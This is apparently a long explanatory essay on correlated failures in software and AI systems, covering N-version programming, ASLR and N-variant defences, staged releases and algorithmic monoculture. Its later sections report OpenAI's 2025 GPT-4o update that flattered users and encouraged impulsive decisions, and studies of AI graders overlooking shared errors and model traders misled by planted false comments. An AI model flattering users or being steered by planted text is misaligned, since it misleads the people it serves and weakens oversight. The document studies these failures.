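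Sha and Hatton disagree mainly about how much a program can be improved by additional testing. Testing tends to first find the faults that cause the most failures, so later corrections prevent fewer failures. In a large database of problem reports from IBM systems, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A second version can protect against many such faults without anyone finding them. In one experiment with professional programmers, a second version masked about 70 percent of the first one's failures. The second version was the better use of money if doubling the first version's budget would have prevented fewer than 70 percent of those failures.

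In the mail example with limited repair crews, the expected yearly loss depends on how the postal service uses the second version. Let *c* be the yearly probability that both versions fail at the same time, while each still has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the service splits its centres between the versions, the loss in millions of dollars is 18.2 + 90*c*. If it runs them side by side and either can take over from the other, the loss is 1,910*c*.

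| Yearly chance that both versions fail together | Expected loss, split | Expected loss, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | $18.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.1% | $18.3 million | $1.9 million |
| 0.5% | $18.7 million | $9.55 million |
| 1% (always together) | $19.1 million | $19.1 million |

A single program causes $19.1 million in losses. Splitting the centres between two versions saves at most about $0.9 million of that, while halving the single program's flaw rate saves $9.55 million and costs half as much as a second version. For a service that would split its centres, testing is the better use of the money.

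Running two versions side by side reduces the loss more than halving the flaw rate through testing does, as long as the versions share fewer than half of their failures. In the example with five demands they shared 64 percent, so testing would still be better. In the 1986 experiment the average pair shared less than 2 percent, which would reduce the loss to about $0.3 million a year. That result would be optimistic for a network where a single unusual event sends every centre the same hard demand. The service would also have to equip every centre to run two programs, and a simple takeover works only if the failed version visibly stops. If it keeps running and misreads addresses, the centre needs some way to tell which version is right.

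A second version can be useful for testing even if nobody deploys it. Testers can give the same inputs to several versions and investigate every disagreement, without working out the correct answers by hand. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 faults in the reactor programs, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the versions share.

Airbus uses diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. In each pair of computers, one monitors the other. If they disagree by too much, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. Certification did not depend on this diversity, which Airbus treated as an additional safeguard. Boeing used different processors in the 777 but decided against diverse software, because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in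 the requirements.

Salako and Strigini (2013) argue in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that the Boeing argument makes the choice look like all or nothing. If one team asks what an ambiguous sentence means and the manager sends the answer to every team, the answer removes one cause of shared mistakes but may also spread one team's way of seeing the problem. Some communication could make a pair of programs more reliable on average than complete isolation would. The aircraft's safety record cannot settle the question, because a well-made single program would also fail very rarely.

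### Versions written by coding agents

The cost of a second version matters less if a language model can write it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) makes this point, noting that *N* versions used to cost about *N* times as much as one. If a second address-reading program cost $1 million instead of $10 million, even splitting the centres could pay for itself in a little over a year.

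In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twenty-seven of these never failed in a million further tests, a larger share than among the students' programs.

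The programs still did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The gap would be wider without one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 tests and accounts for most of the expected joint failures. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected by chance.

The most common mistake was again geometric. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, they fit inside a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, so a buyer who chose different suppliers and languages could still have ended up with two programs that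 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of about three, compared with 19 for the students' programs. One shared mistake is enough to explain the difference. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, about 31 percent of trios would contain at least two of them, and the average trio would fail on 131 tests, as Ron and colleagues found. Voting seems to have removed nearly all the other failures, including almost all those of the very poor program. But without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173, and on the same assumption voting would have reduced it by less than a third.

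Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It shows that voting protects well against an unusually bad program, but voting was much less effective against the mistake the agents were most likely to make. The experiment used a single specification, and each combination of model, agent system and language produced only one program, so a repetition might find a different mistake or none as widespread.

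### Several programs on one network

Ethereum is a large network whose members use separately written programs every day to keep a shared financial ledger. Its *validators* deposit ether, the network's currency, and earn rewards for proposing and voting on new blocks of transactions. Each validator runs a *client*, a program that follows the network's rules. Separate teams have written several clients, including Prysm, Lighthouse and Teku. A block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for it.

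Most split populations receive different demands in different places, but Ethereum's validators all receive the same blocks and votes. Its clients can therefore fail together in much the same way as versions that run side by side.

On 4 December 2025, a day after a network-wide upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all the computers running Prysm became overloaded. The *Post Fusaka issues summary* attributes this to outdated votes, which made Prysm reconstruct old states of the ledger. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, reports that the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours. Validator participation fell as low as 75 percent. Operators could fix the problem by restarting Prysm with a different setting.

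Blocks continued to become final because participation stayed above two-thirds. Patrick, in *What broke Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade?*, credits both client diversity and the quick fix, and puts the lost rewards at about 382 ether. Diversity was probably essential. If Prysm had still had the 37.6 percent of validators it had in May 2023, and all of them had dropped out, participation would have fallen to about 62 percent, below the two-thirds needed.

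Two separately written Ethereum clients failed together in 2023. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* describes how Prysm and another client both used too much computing power on "mostly worthless" votes. Participation fell to 30.7 percent at one point, and blocks stopped becoming final. Such a flood of votes seems to be what Eckhardt and Lee call a difficult demand, since it overloaded two clients at once and a similar flood overloaded Prysm again two years later.

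Ethereum's rules also make some joint failures more expensive for each participant. A validator that signs contradictory votes loses more of its deposit if others do the same at around the same time. The main penalty, as a percentage of each offender's deposit, is three times the percentage of all deposits held by validators who offend within about 36 days. If offenders hold 1 percent of all deposits, each loses 3 percent of its own. If they hold 20 percent, each loses 60 percent, and if they hold a third or more, each loses everything. Up to a third, the total loss grows with the square of the offenders' share, so the rules create a convex loss. This gives validators a private reason to choose an uncommon client, a reason the companies in the earlier operating-system example lacked. The December fault did not lead to this penalty because Prysm's users missed votes rather than signing contradictory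 ones.

Validators remain unevenly divided among clients despite the incentive. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* measured client use among validators that receive blocks through one service. Between January and December 2025, the share using only Prysm fell from 28 to about 15 percent, while the share using only Lighthouse rose from 26 to 39 percent, or 45 percent of validators whose client was known. Customers of one service may not be typical, and participation in the December incident fell by more than Prysm's share of this sample. But if Lighthouse had a similar share of the whole network, the same kind of fault in Lighthouse would have stopped blocks from becoming final, even if every other client worked normally.

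## Varying the copies without paying for a second design

A second version of a program guards against flaws in the first, but someone has to design and maintain it. In 1997, Forrest and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, in which a machine varies the details of each copy in ways that users never notice. Designers can also send updates to some copies before others, or keep an older or simpler way of doing the job in reserve. Each of these methods prevents only some flaws from affecting every copy in the same way.

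### Moving the code around in memory

A program's instructions and data sit at numbered positions in memory, called addresses. The Slammer worm exploited a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a message that is too long can overwrite the address where the program will continue after its current task. An attacker who replaces that address with the address of code useful to the attack takes control. If all the copies have the same layout, the attacker can find the useful code's address on their own machine and use it against every copy.

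*Address-space layout randomization* (ASLR) makes the layouts differ by having the operating system load the parts of a program at random positions, usually new ones each time the program starts. The operating system also fills in the addresses that the program needs. An attack built for one copy then sends another copy to a position that holds something else or nothing, so that copy normally crashes instead of doing what the attacker intended. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can add variety by arranging each copy's functions in a different order.

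Copies of a program can be varied with very little overhead. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) added address randomization to OSv, a small operating system for cloud servers. Its instances had previously had nearly identical memory layouts. Startup time, running speed and memory use stayed about the same.

The protection depends on how many positions an attacker has to try. With *n* bits of randomness there are 2ⁿ of them. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested a Linux system on 32-bit machines, where the code library that their attack needed could start at 65,536 positions (16 bits). They added a typical overflow flaw to the Apache web server and attacked it over a network:

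1. The attacker sends a message containing a guess at the address of a function that makes the program pause.
2. If the guess is wrong, the process that handles the message crashes. Apache starts a replacement with the same layout, and the attacker tries the next position.
3. If the guess is right, the connection hangs for 16 seconds.
4. The library moves as a single block, so the attacker can now calculate where everything in it is. A second message makes the server run commands of his choice.

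Over ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range from 29 to 810.

Even choosing a new layout after every crash would only have doubled the attacker's work, from 32,768 attempts to 65,536, which is the same as adding one bit of randomness. He needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average against a fixed layout, because he never has to repeat a guess, and 2ⁿ if the layout changes each time. An administrator could shut the server down after a few crashes, but then anyone could take it offline with a few bad messages.

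Randomization also doesn't prevent the copies from crashing together. Suppose Slammer's victims had 16 bits of randomness. An infected machine at first reached about seven vulnerable ones a minute, each with a single message. It would have taken over only one in 65,536 of them, or about one every six and a half days. The cascade would have ended, but the other machines would still have crashed. A worm that kept trying one machine until it succeeded would be slowed much less. At 216 seconds per victim, the number of infected machines could in principle still double every few minutes, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

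Shacham and colleagues considered 64-bit machines the most promising remedy and expected them to leave at least 40 bits for randomization. Current systems have improved on 16 bits, but not by that much and not everywhere. Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, measured how much positions vary on desktop computers, restarting some of them thousands of times. At their reference rate of 300 attempts a second, trying every position would take roughly this long:

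| What the attacker has to find | Bits of randomness | Time to try every position |
|---|---|---|
| Program code or a small library, Linux | 28.8 | 19 days |
| Large library, Linux since version 5.18 | 19.0 | 30 minutes |
| Library, Windows 11 | 19.0 | 28 minutes |
| Program code, Windows 11 | 17.0 | 7 minutes |
| Program code, macOS on Apple's M1 chip | 11.6 | 10 seconds |

On Linux, large libraries also had 28.8 bits until version 5.18, when a change that speeds up memory handling restricted the memory addresses where they could start. The times assume that the program restarts after every crash. An attacker who gets only one attempt per machine has poor odds in every row.

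An attacker may not have to guess an address, because some flaws reveal one. *HAVE* (2026) compares two attacks on a system with several protections, including randomization. An ordinary overflow failed in all 100 trials. An attack that first made the program disclose an address succeeded in about a third of trials, and randomization only helped slow it from 9 to 71 milliseconds.

### Mistakes that survive the shuffle

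Randomization has to leave a program's results unchanged for the program to keep working, so it also preserves the wrong results. A program that misreads a certain handwritten 7 will misread it wherever the program is loaded in memory. If Ariane 5's two guidance units had arranged their memory differently, both would still have failed when converting the same velocity to 16 bits.

Accidental memory errors are a partial exception. A program that writes past the end of a list may overwrite important data in one layout and unused space in another. Emery Berger and Benjamin Zorn used this principle to build a system that runs several copies with different random layouts and continues with those whose outputs match. The system can survive a stray write that is harmless in enough of the layouts, but if the program's logic is wrong, all the copies will produce the same wrong answer.

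### Two variants that one message cannot take over

ASLR relies on keeping a program's memory layout secret, but an attacker can guess or steal it. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that needs no secrets. It automatically makes two or more variants of one program, gives every input to all of them, and stops them if they behave differently.

In the simplest arrangement, one variant uses only addresses that begin with a binary 0 and the other uses only addresses that begin with a 1. They do the same thing on normal inputs. An attacker who wants to send the program to a particular address has to include that address in his message, which goes to both variants. If the address begins with 0, it may take over the first variant, but it is invalid in the second, which crashes. The monitor detects the crash and stops both variants before either can send anything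 out. This stops every such attack, even if the attacker knows exactly how the variants differ, whereas ordinary randomization with a single bit would stop only half.

The guarantee requires that the variants be in equivalent states whenever they receive a normal input, and that any input of the given class that takes over one variant cause a detectable error in another. Cox and colleagues could argue that a real server met these conditions but could not fully prove it. The guarantee also covers only attacks that need a complete address. An attack can succeed in both variants if it uses relative distances, such as "40 bytes further on", or if it overwrites only the end of an existing address and leaves the first bit unchanged.

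They built another pair of variants against attacks that insert new instructions. Every legitimate instruction carries a tag, 10101010 in one variant and 01010101 in the other, and the system does not run an instruction with the wrong tag. An attacker cannot put both tags on the same instruction. But he can still misuse instructions already in the program, as Shacham and colleagues did.

Running everything twice takes more computing power. On a lightly loaded Apache server, the pair with separate addresses took only 17.6 percent longer to respond than a single program, because the server spent most of its time reading and sending data, which the system did once for both variants. On a fully loaded server, that pair handled 48 percent fewer requests and took nearly twice as long to respond. The tagged pair handled 37 percent as much as an ordinary server. A company with busy servers would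 therefore need about two to three times as many servers, but it would still pay for only one design.

Comparing variants can also cause false alarms. In an early prototype that ran the variants on separate machines, a web page that displayed the time could look like an attack because the two clocks differed slightly. Running both variants on one machine removed most such differences, but the variants of a program that does several things at once can still diverge without an attack.

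Cox and colleagues count it as a success if an attack that could have stolen or altered data can at worst shut the service down. That is a large gain for a bank protecting its records, but a smaller one for a telephone network, which has to keep running. If every sorting centre ran the same pair of variants, an attacker could still stop all of them by sending each the same message. To keep the service running, operators would have to restart the centres faster than the attacker could send more messages.

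Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues later extended the method in *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, giving the variants different representations of the same data to catch attacks that corrupt data rather than addresses. Polinsky, Martin and colleagues also extended it, letting administrators of web applications choose a weaker guarantee that requires less computation. None of these methods exposes a logic error, because both variants make the same mistake and the monitor detects no difference. For those flaws, Cox and colleagues suggest adding a separately designed program as a third variant, which brings back the cost of a second design.

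### Ten centres before the other 990

A vendor can also update copies at different times. In a *staged release*, the vendor sends an update to a small group, watches for trouble, and then either extends it to larger groups or *rolls back*, returning the first group to the previous release.

Suppose the postal service receives an update that stops any sorting centre within an hour of installation. If the service has repair crews for only 50 centres, installing the update everywhere at once would cost $1.91 billion. If it installs the update in ten centres first, or 1 percent, and waits a day, only those ten stop and the loss is $2 million. When an update works, the wait means that the other 990 centres get its improvements a day later.

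Less obvious flaws may get past the trial. Suppose a flaw has a 5 percent chance of stopping a centre on any given day, independently of the others. A trial in ten centres has a 40 percent chance of exposing it in one day and a 64 percent chance in two, while a trial in 50 centres has a 92 percent chance in one day. If the trial misses the flaw and all 1,000 centres get the update, about 50 will stop on the first day. The crews can handle that many, and the service can then roll back the rest. As long as centres fail independently, a flaw rare enough to escape a small trial will stop centres slowly enough for the service to respond.

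CrowdStrike's crash of July 2024 shows why vendors have to roll out a program's data files in stages, as well as the program itself. CrowdStrike had released the flawed version of Falcon first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, but no file at that point triggered the flaw. Testing the July file on a few thousand machines first would very probably have exposed the flaw within minutes.

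CrowdStrike now sends such files to one group at a time and waits after each. It also fixed the flaw and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of its list of values. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a particular version of the files for as long as they like. Falcon can also detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode, which matters because a vendor cannot roll back a machine that crashes before it can receive the old file.

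Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes the same gap. New software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic rollback. But configuration changes, like the file behind the November 2025 outage, reached 90 percent of Cloudflare's servers within seconds. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after that outage, another configuration change cut off 28 percent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had made it in a hurry to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

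By spring 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in stages too. One of its services sends updates to free customers first, so they bear more of the risk than paying customers. Stages need not be slow, since that service started more than 50 releases in one week. Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. Neither company's account gives the number of bad updates the new stages have stopped, which would be the best evidence that they work.

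Waiting is risky when the update closes a hole that attackers are already using. Suppose a bad update and a successful attack would do equal damage, and one more day of trial would expose a bad update. Then waiting is worthwhile only if the update is more likely to be bad than the attack is to come that day. The pressure to hurry is growing. By CrowdStrike's count, Microsoft's monthly patches covered 415 vulnerabilities in August 2026, 972 in September and 1,413 in October. More patches increase the chance of installing a bad one, but they also leave machines that wait with more known holes.

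### A flaw that waits for New Year's Day

Suppose the postal service's update contains a flaw that does nothing until 1 January. The service installs the update in ten centres in November, sees no problem for two weeks, and extends it to the rest by mid-December. On 1 January all 1,000 centres stop, and the loss is the full $1.91 billion. The ten trial centres had run the update for weeks longer than the others, but the flaw could not take effect in them before 1 January either.

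Keeping some centres on the previous release helps a little if the latest release introduced the flaw. With 100 of the 1,000 centres one release behind, 900 stop and the loss falls to $1.71 billion. If the previous release has the flaw too, all 1,000 stop. A cheaper precaution is to run a few test machines with their clocks set several weeks ahead, so that they reach January while the centres are still in November, but this catches only flaws that depend on the date.

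### Sorting by hand

A fallback can limit the damage from a failure even when nobody foresaw the trigger. It might be a person working through a tray of letters by hand, or a few lines of code that do a cruder version of the job. A fallback is in a sense a second design, but it is cheap to build because it only has to keep the most important work going.

Cloudflare has built fallbacks into its software. If a server receives a configuration file it cannot read, it keeps using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no such file, it either lets traffic through without the check ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"), depending on which would do less harm. For the bot filter, letting some bots in is much better than turning everyone away. An old file doesn't help against a date-triggered flaw, because the date is the same whichever file the server uses.

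A fallback must also work without the system that failed. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's own security systems blocked engineers from some of the tools they needed for the repair. In November, many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare service that was down. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised the emergency procedures.

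Such practice is the main running cost of a fallback. Suppose sorting by hand would halve the $2 million loss at each of the 950 centres that repair crews cannot reach quickly. That would save $950 million in a total stoppage. If the chance of a total stoppage is 1 percent a year, the saving averages $9.5 million a year, so the service could justify spending up to $9,500 a year per centre on equipment, training and drills. If half the centres forgot how to sort by hand, the fallback would be worth half as much. After twenty years without a stoppage, a manager may well see the drills as waste, although the chance of a stoppage has not changed.

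The methods compare as follows:

| Type of flaw | Random layouts | Paired variants | Staged release | Simpler fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flaw, attack needs a known address | Prevent most takeovers, but copies may crash | Prevent takeover, but copies may shut down | No help | Limits the loss if copies stop |
| Existing flaw, attack first reveals an address | Prevent some takeovers | Prevent takeover, but copies may shut down | No help | Limits the loss if copies stop |
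| Existing flaw, attack uses only relative distances | No help if blocks move whole | No help from separate addresses | No help | Limits the loss if copies stop |
| Logic error in an update that stops copies within hours | No help | No help | Confines it to the first group | Limits the loss |
| Old logic error that a new file exposes | No help | No help | Confines it if the vendor stages the file | Limits the loss |
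| Logic error that a date exposes | No help | No help | No help | Limits the loss |
| Logic error that gives wrong answers without a crash | No help | No help | Helps if someone checks the answers | Helps only after someone notices |

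## Trained models that serve many users

Staged releases and fallbacks are least effective against flaws that produce wrong answers without a crash, and most errors in trained models are like this. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters that a computer adjusted to fit examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. If a model that reads postcodes on letters misreads a handwritten 7, it returns a wrong but normal-looking postcode and goes on to the next letter.

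Nobody knows the complete failure set of a large conventional program either, but its makers can look for flaws in the code, as the engineers of Ariane 5's guidance units did. A trained model has no line of code that contains its rule for recognizing a 7, so its developers learn about its failure set mostly by trying examples, and they can try only those they think of or happen to collect.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only organizations with large resources can afford to train the most advanced models, so there are few such models and many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar ones. Developers often start from a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data that they can adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) note in *Picking on the Same Person* that a foundation model has to be reused many times to justify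 its cost. Models adapted from the same foundation model are not exact copies, but they share a large component, just as the different corn hybrids of 1970 shared their cytoplasm.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and by the next day the update had reached everyone. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

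OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how memory and recent data were handled. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

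Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped. In the postal example, trying an update in more centres makes a flaw easier to find because a stopped centre is an obvious sign of trouble. OpenAI's trial measured whether users approved of the model, and the flaw made them more likely to approve, so more users would have meant more favourable ratings.

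Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, and this quickly reduced the problem. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Sharing one system made the repair easier because a single change to the instructions reached all the conversations.

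OpenAI does not estimate how much harm the update did. Most of it probably added up person by person, because bad advice to one user does not usually make bad advice to another worse. This can change when a model's users compete with one another or trade in the same market.

### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

Employers who compete for the same applicants may all buy the same screening program. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied such *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Earlier critics had mostly worried about unexpected shocks that would make a shared algorithm fail for everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without such a shock.

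Here is a small example of their model, with invented numbers. Two firms each have one vacancy, and three people apply, one excellent and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its ranking who is still available. Each firm has its own evaluator, who ranks the excellent applicant first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise. The two evaluators err independently. A vendor offers a program that ranks her first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

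If both firms rely on their own evaluators, they miss the excellent applicant only when both evaluators do, which happens 16 percent of the time. One of the firms therefore hires her 84 percent of the time, and each firm has a 42 percent chance of getting her. If both use the program, they miss her whenever the program does, so the total falls to 80 percent and each firm's chance to 40 percent. Yet each firm does better by buying the program, whatever its rival does:

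| Chance that a firm hires the excellent applicant | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the program | 56% | 40% |

The 56 percent is the average of two cases. If the only firm using the program chooses first, it hires her 80 percent of the time. If it chooses second, it hires her 32 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.8), because its rival must first have missed her.

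When the two firms evaluate applicants separately, one may recognize the excellent applicant even if the other misses her. They lose that second chance by sharing a program, though a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for it. In the example, both firms gain from sharing a program that recognizes her more than 84 percent of the time. If it recognizes her less than 75 percent of the time, one firm will prefer to keep its own evaluator. Both firms choose the program and end up worse off only when the rate is between those figures. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

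They prove that, under two conditions, some more accurate algorithm always has this effect, however good the firms' own evaluators are. One condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The other is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of each is still better, on average, than the person in second place. Under this second condition, a hiring committee with two vacancies should fill one, rank everyone afresh the next day, and hire the highest-ranked remaining person on the new list instead of the runner-up on the old one.

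Both conditions hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. They do not hold in every model. In one model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In a simulation of another, with 15 candidates, the firm choosing second did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate ranking of its own.

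The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one, two firms lose about 4 percent of their combined benefit. In another, each of three firms gets a benefit of 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible total benefit, for any number of firms and sources of advice. This bound cannot apply where a bad hire does a firm more harm than good, because the total can then be negative.

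### The same applicant, rejected everywhere

A shared algorithm may also reject the same person again and again. Bommasani and colleagues call this *outcome homogenization* and were the first to define a measure of it. For *k* decision-makers, the measure is

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ fail the same person})}{P_1 \times P_2 \times \cdots \times P_k}$$

where $P_i$ is the share of people whom decision-maker *i* fails. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, both reject 1 percent, and *H* is 1. If they use the same program, both reject 10 percent, and *H* is 10.

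The study used public data sets on German loans and the US population to test whether systems that share components fail the same people more often. Some groups of models were trained on the same people's records, and others on records of different people from the same data set. Models with the same training data generally had a higher *H* but were about as accurate as the others, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a fairness test that compares groups could miss it.

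Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results for foundation models. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of one small data set, while the foundation model had learned from far more images. If so, a shared component can reduce shared errors when it replaces a narrower one that the models would have shared anyway.

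*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions by pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played computer games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for the position either recommended them or did not. Most employers had their own models, but pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and applied many models to the same results.

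Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them. If each position independently rejected half its applicants, the figure would be about 0.1 percent. The researchers calculated how often people would be rejected from every position if decisions were independent and each position kept its actual rejection rate. Total rejection was more common than this for every number of applications. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, total rejection was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent.

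The excess at pymetrics could come from differences among applicants rather than from the shared vendor. A weak applicant will often fail everywhere even if every employer judges independently. Suppose half the applicants have a 70 percent chance of rejection at each position and the other half have a 14 percent chance. The average is 42 percent, close to the rate at pymetrics, but about 1.4 percent of applicants would fail at all ten positions, roughly 80 times as many as if every applicant had a 42 percent chance. The earlier experiment does not test this explanation, because its designers made the invented applicants about equally appealing.

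The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people do not apply for every job. When the researchers sampled positions that similar applicants had applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

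Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one ranking or ninety. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, since the best applicants may have already taken other jobs. This is a strong objection for jobs, at least when employers fill all their vacancies. It does not apply to lenders that approve everyone above a fixed score, because sharing an algorithm then leaves more people with no offer.

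Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent judgements more seriously, but argue that a vendor could restore them by combining several algorithms into one. In the hiring example, a single program could contain both firms' evaluators and use a different one for each firm, which would bring the total back to 84 percent. They are unsure whether this would be practical. A combined program would still come from one vendor, so a bad update could affect both firms at once.

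### Models from different companies

A customer can avoid some shared failures by using a second supplier. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update, other companies' models did not change. But a second supplier helps less with wrong answers if its model has learned to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On a leaderboard run by Stanford, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, against about 13 percent expected by chance.

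More accurate models agreed more often. On the Stanford leaderboard, agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher for two models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, being from the same company added nearly 7 points, while higher accuracy added about 5. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

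The 60 percent figure describes only the questions that both models got wrong, and does not show how many such questions there were. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and a user trusts an answer only if both models give it. If both are wrong on 1 percent of questions and agree on 60 percent of those, the user will accept a wrong answer on 0.6 percent of questions. If both are wrong on 5 percent, the user will accept a wrong answer on 3 percent. Either rate is much lower than the 10 percent from one model, though the user would need another way to answer the questions on which the models disagree.

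Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm invited the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If all the firms used one ranking, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview, however many firms there were. When 20 firms each chose a model at random, about 20 percent got none. If those firms ranked applicants at random instead, only 0.3 percent would get none, but that is not a sensible target because it ignores the résumés.

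Shared errors are more dangerous when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the others' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when the graders had made the same mistake. Gradient Institute (2026) warns of the same problem in teams of AI agents. When several agents check a result and all agree, a person overseeing them will naturally take their agreement as a sign of reliability, though it may come from a shared weakness.

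### Model traders and a false rumour

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that shared errors can also move a market. They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 invented situations. They then removed the part of each response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The remaining responses were correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation.

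Correlation limits how much the models' departures can cancel out. The variance for one model was 0.021, and the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010 however many models took part. By the formula for the effective number, these models could together count as at most about two independent traders.

The researchers then simulated a market for a single asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. As the share of model traders increased, the price followed the true value more closely. When only models traded, the price differed from the true value by an average of about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Their similar behaviour was useful here because they all pushed the price towards the true value.

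The models' similar behaviour became harmful when the researchers gave every model trader eight false comments a round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only model traders, the average gap between the price and the true value rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Random traders did better because they ignored the comments. The share of the models' orders that moved the price towards its true value fell from 100 percent with neutral comments to between 42 and 68 percent with the false ones.

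The false comments acted as a shared trigger, and the experiment shows how much damage such a trigger can do when nearly everyone trades with the same model. The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because each market contained copies of only one model. The simulations therefore did not test whether a mixture of advanced models would be riskier than a mixture of simple ones. That claim depends mainly on the first experiment, which used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models.

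### How much agreement should one expect?

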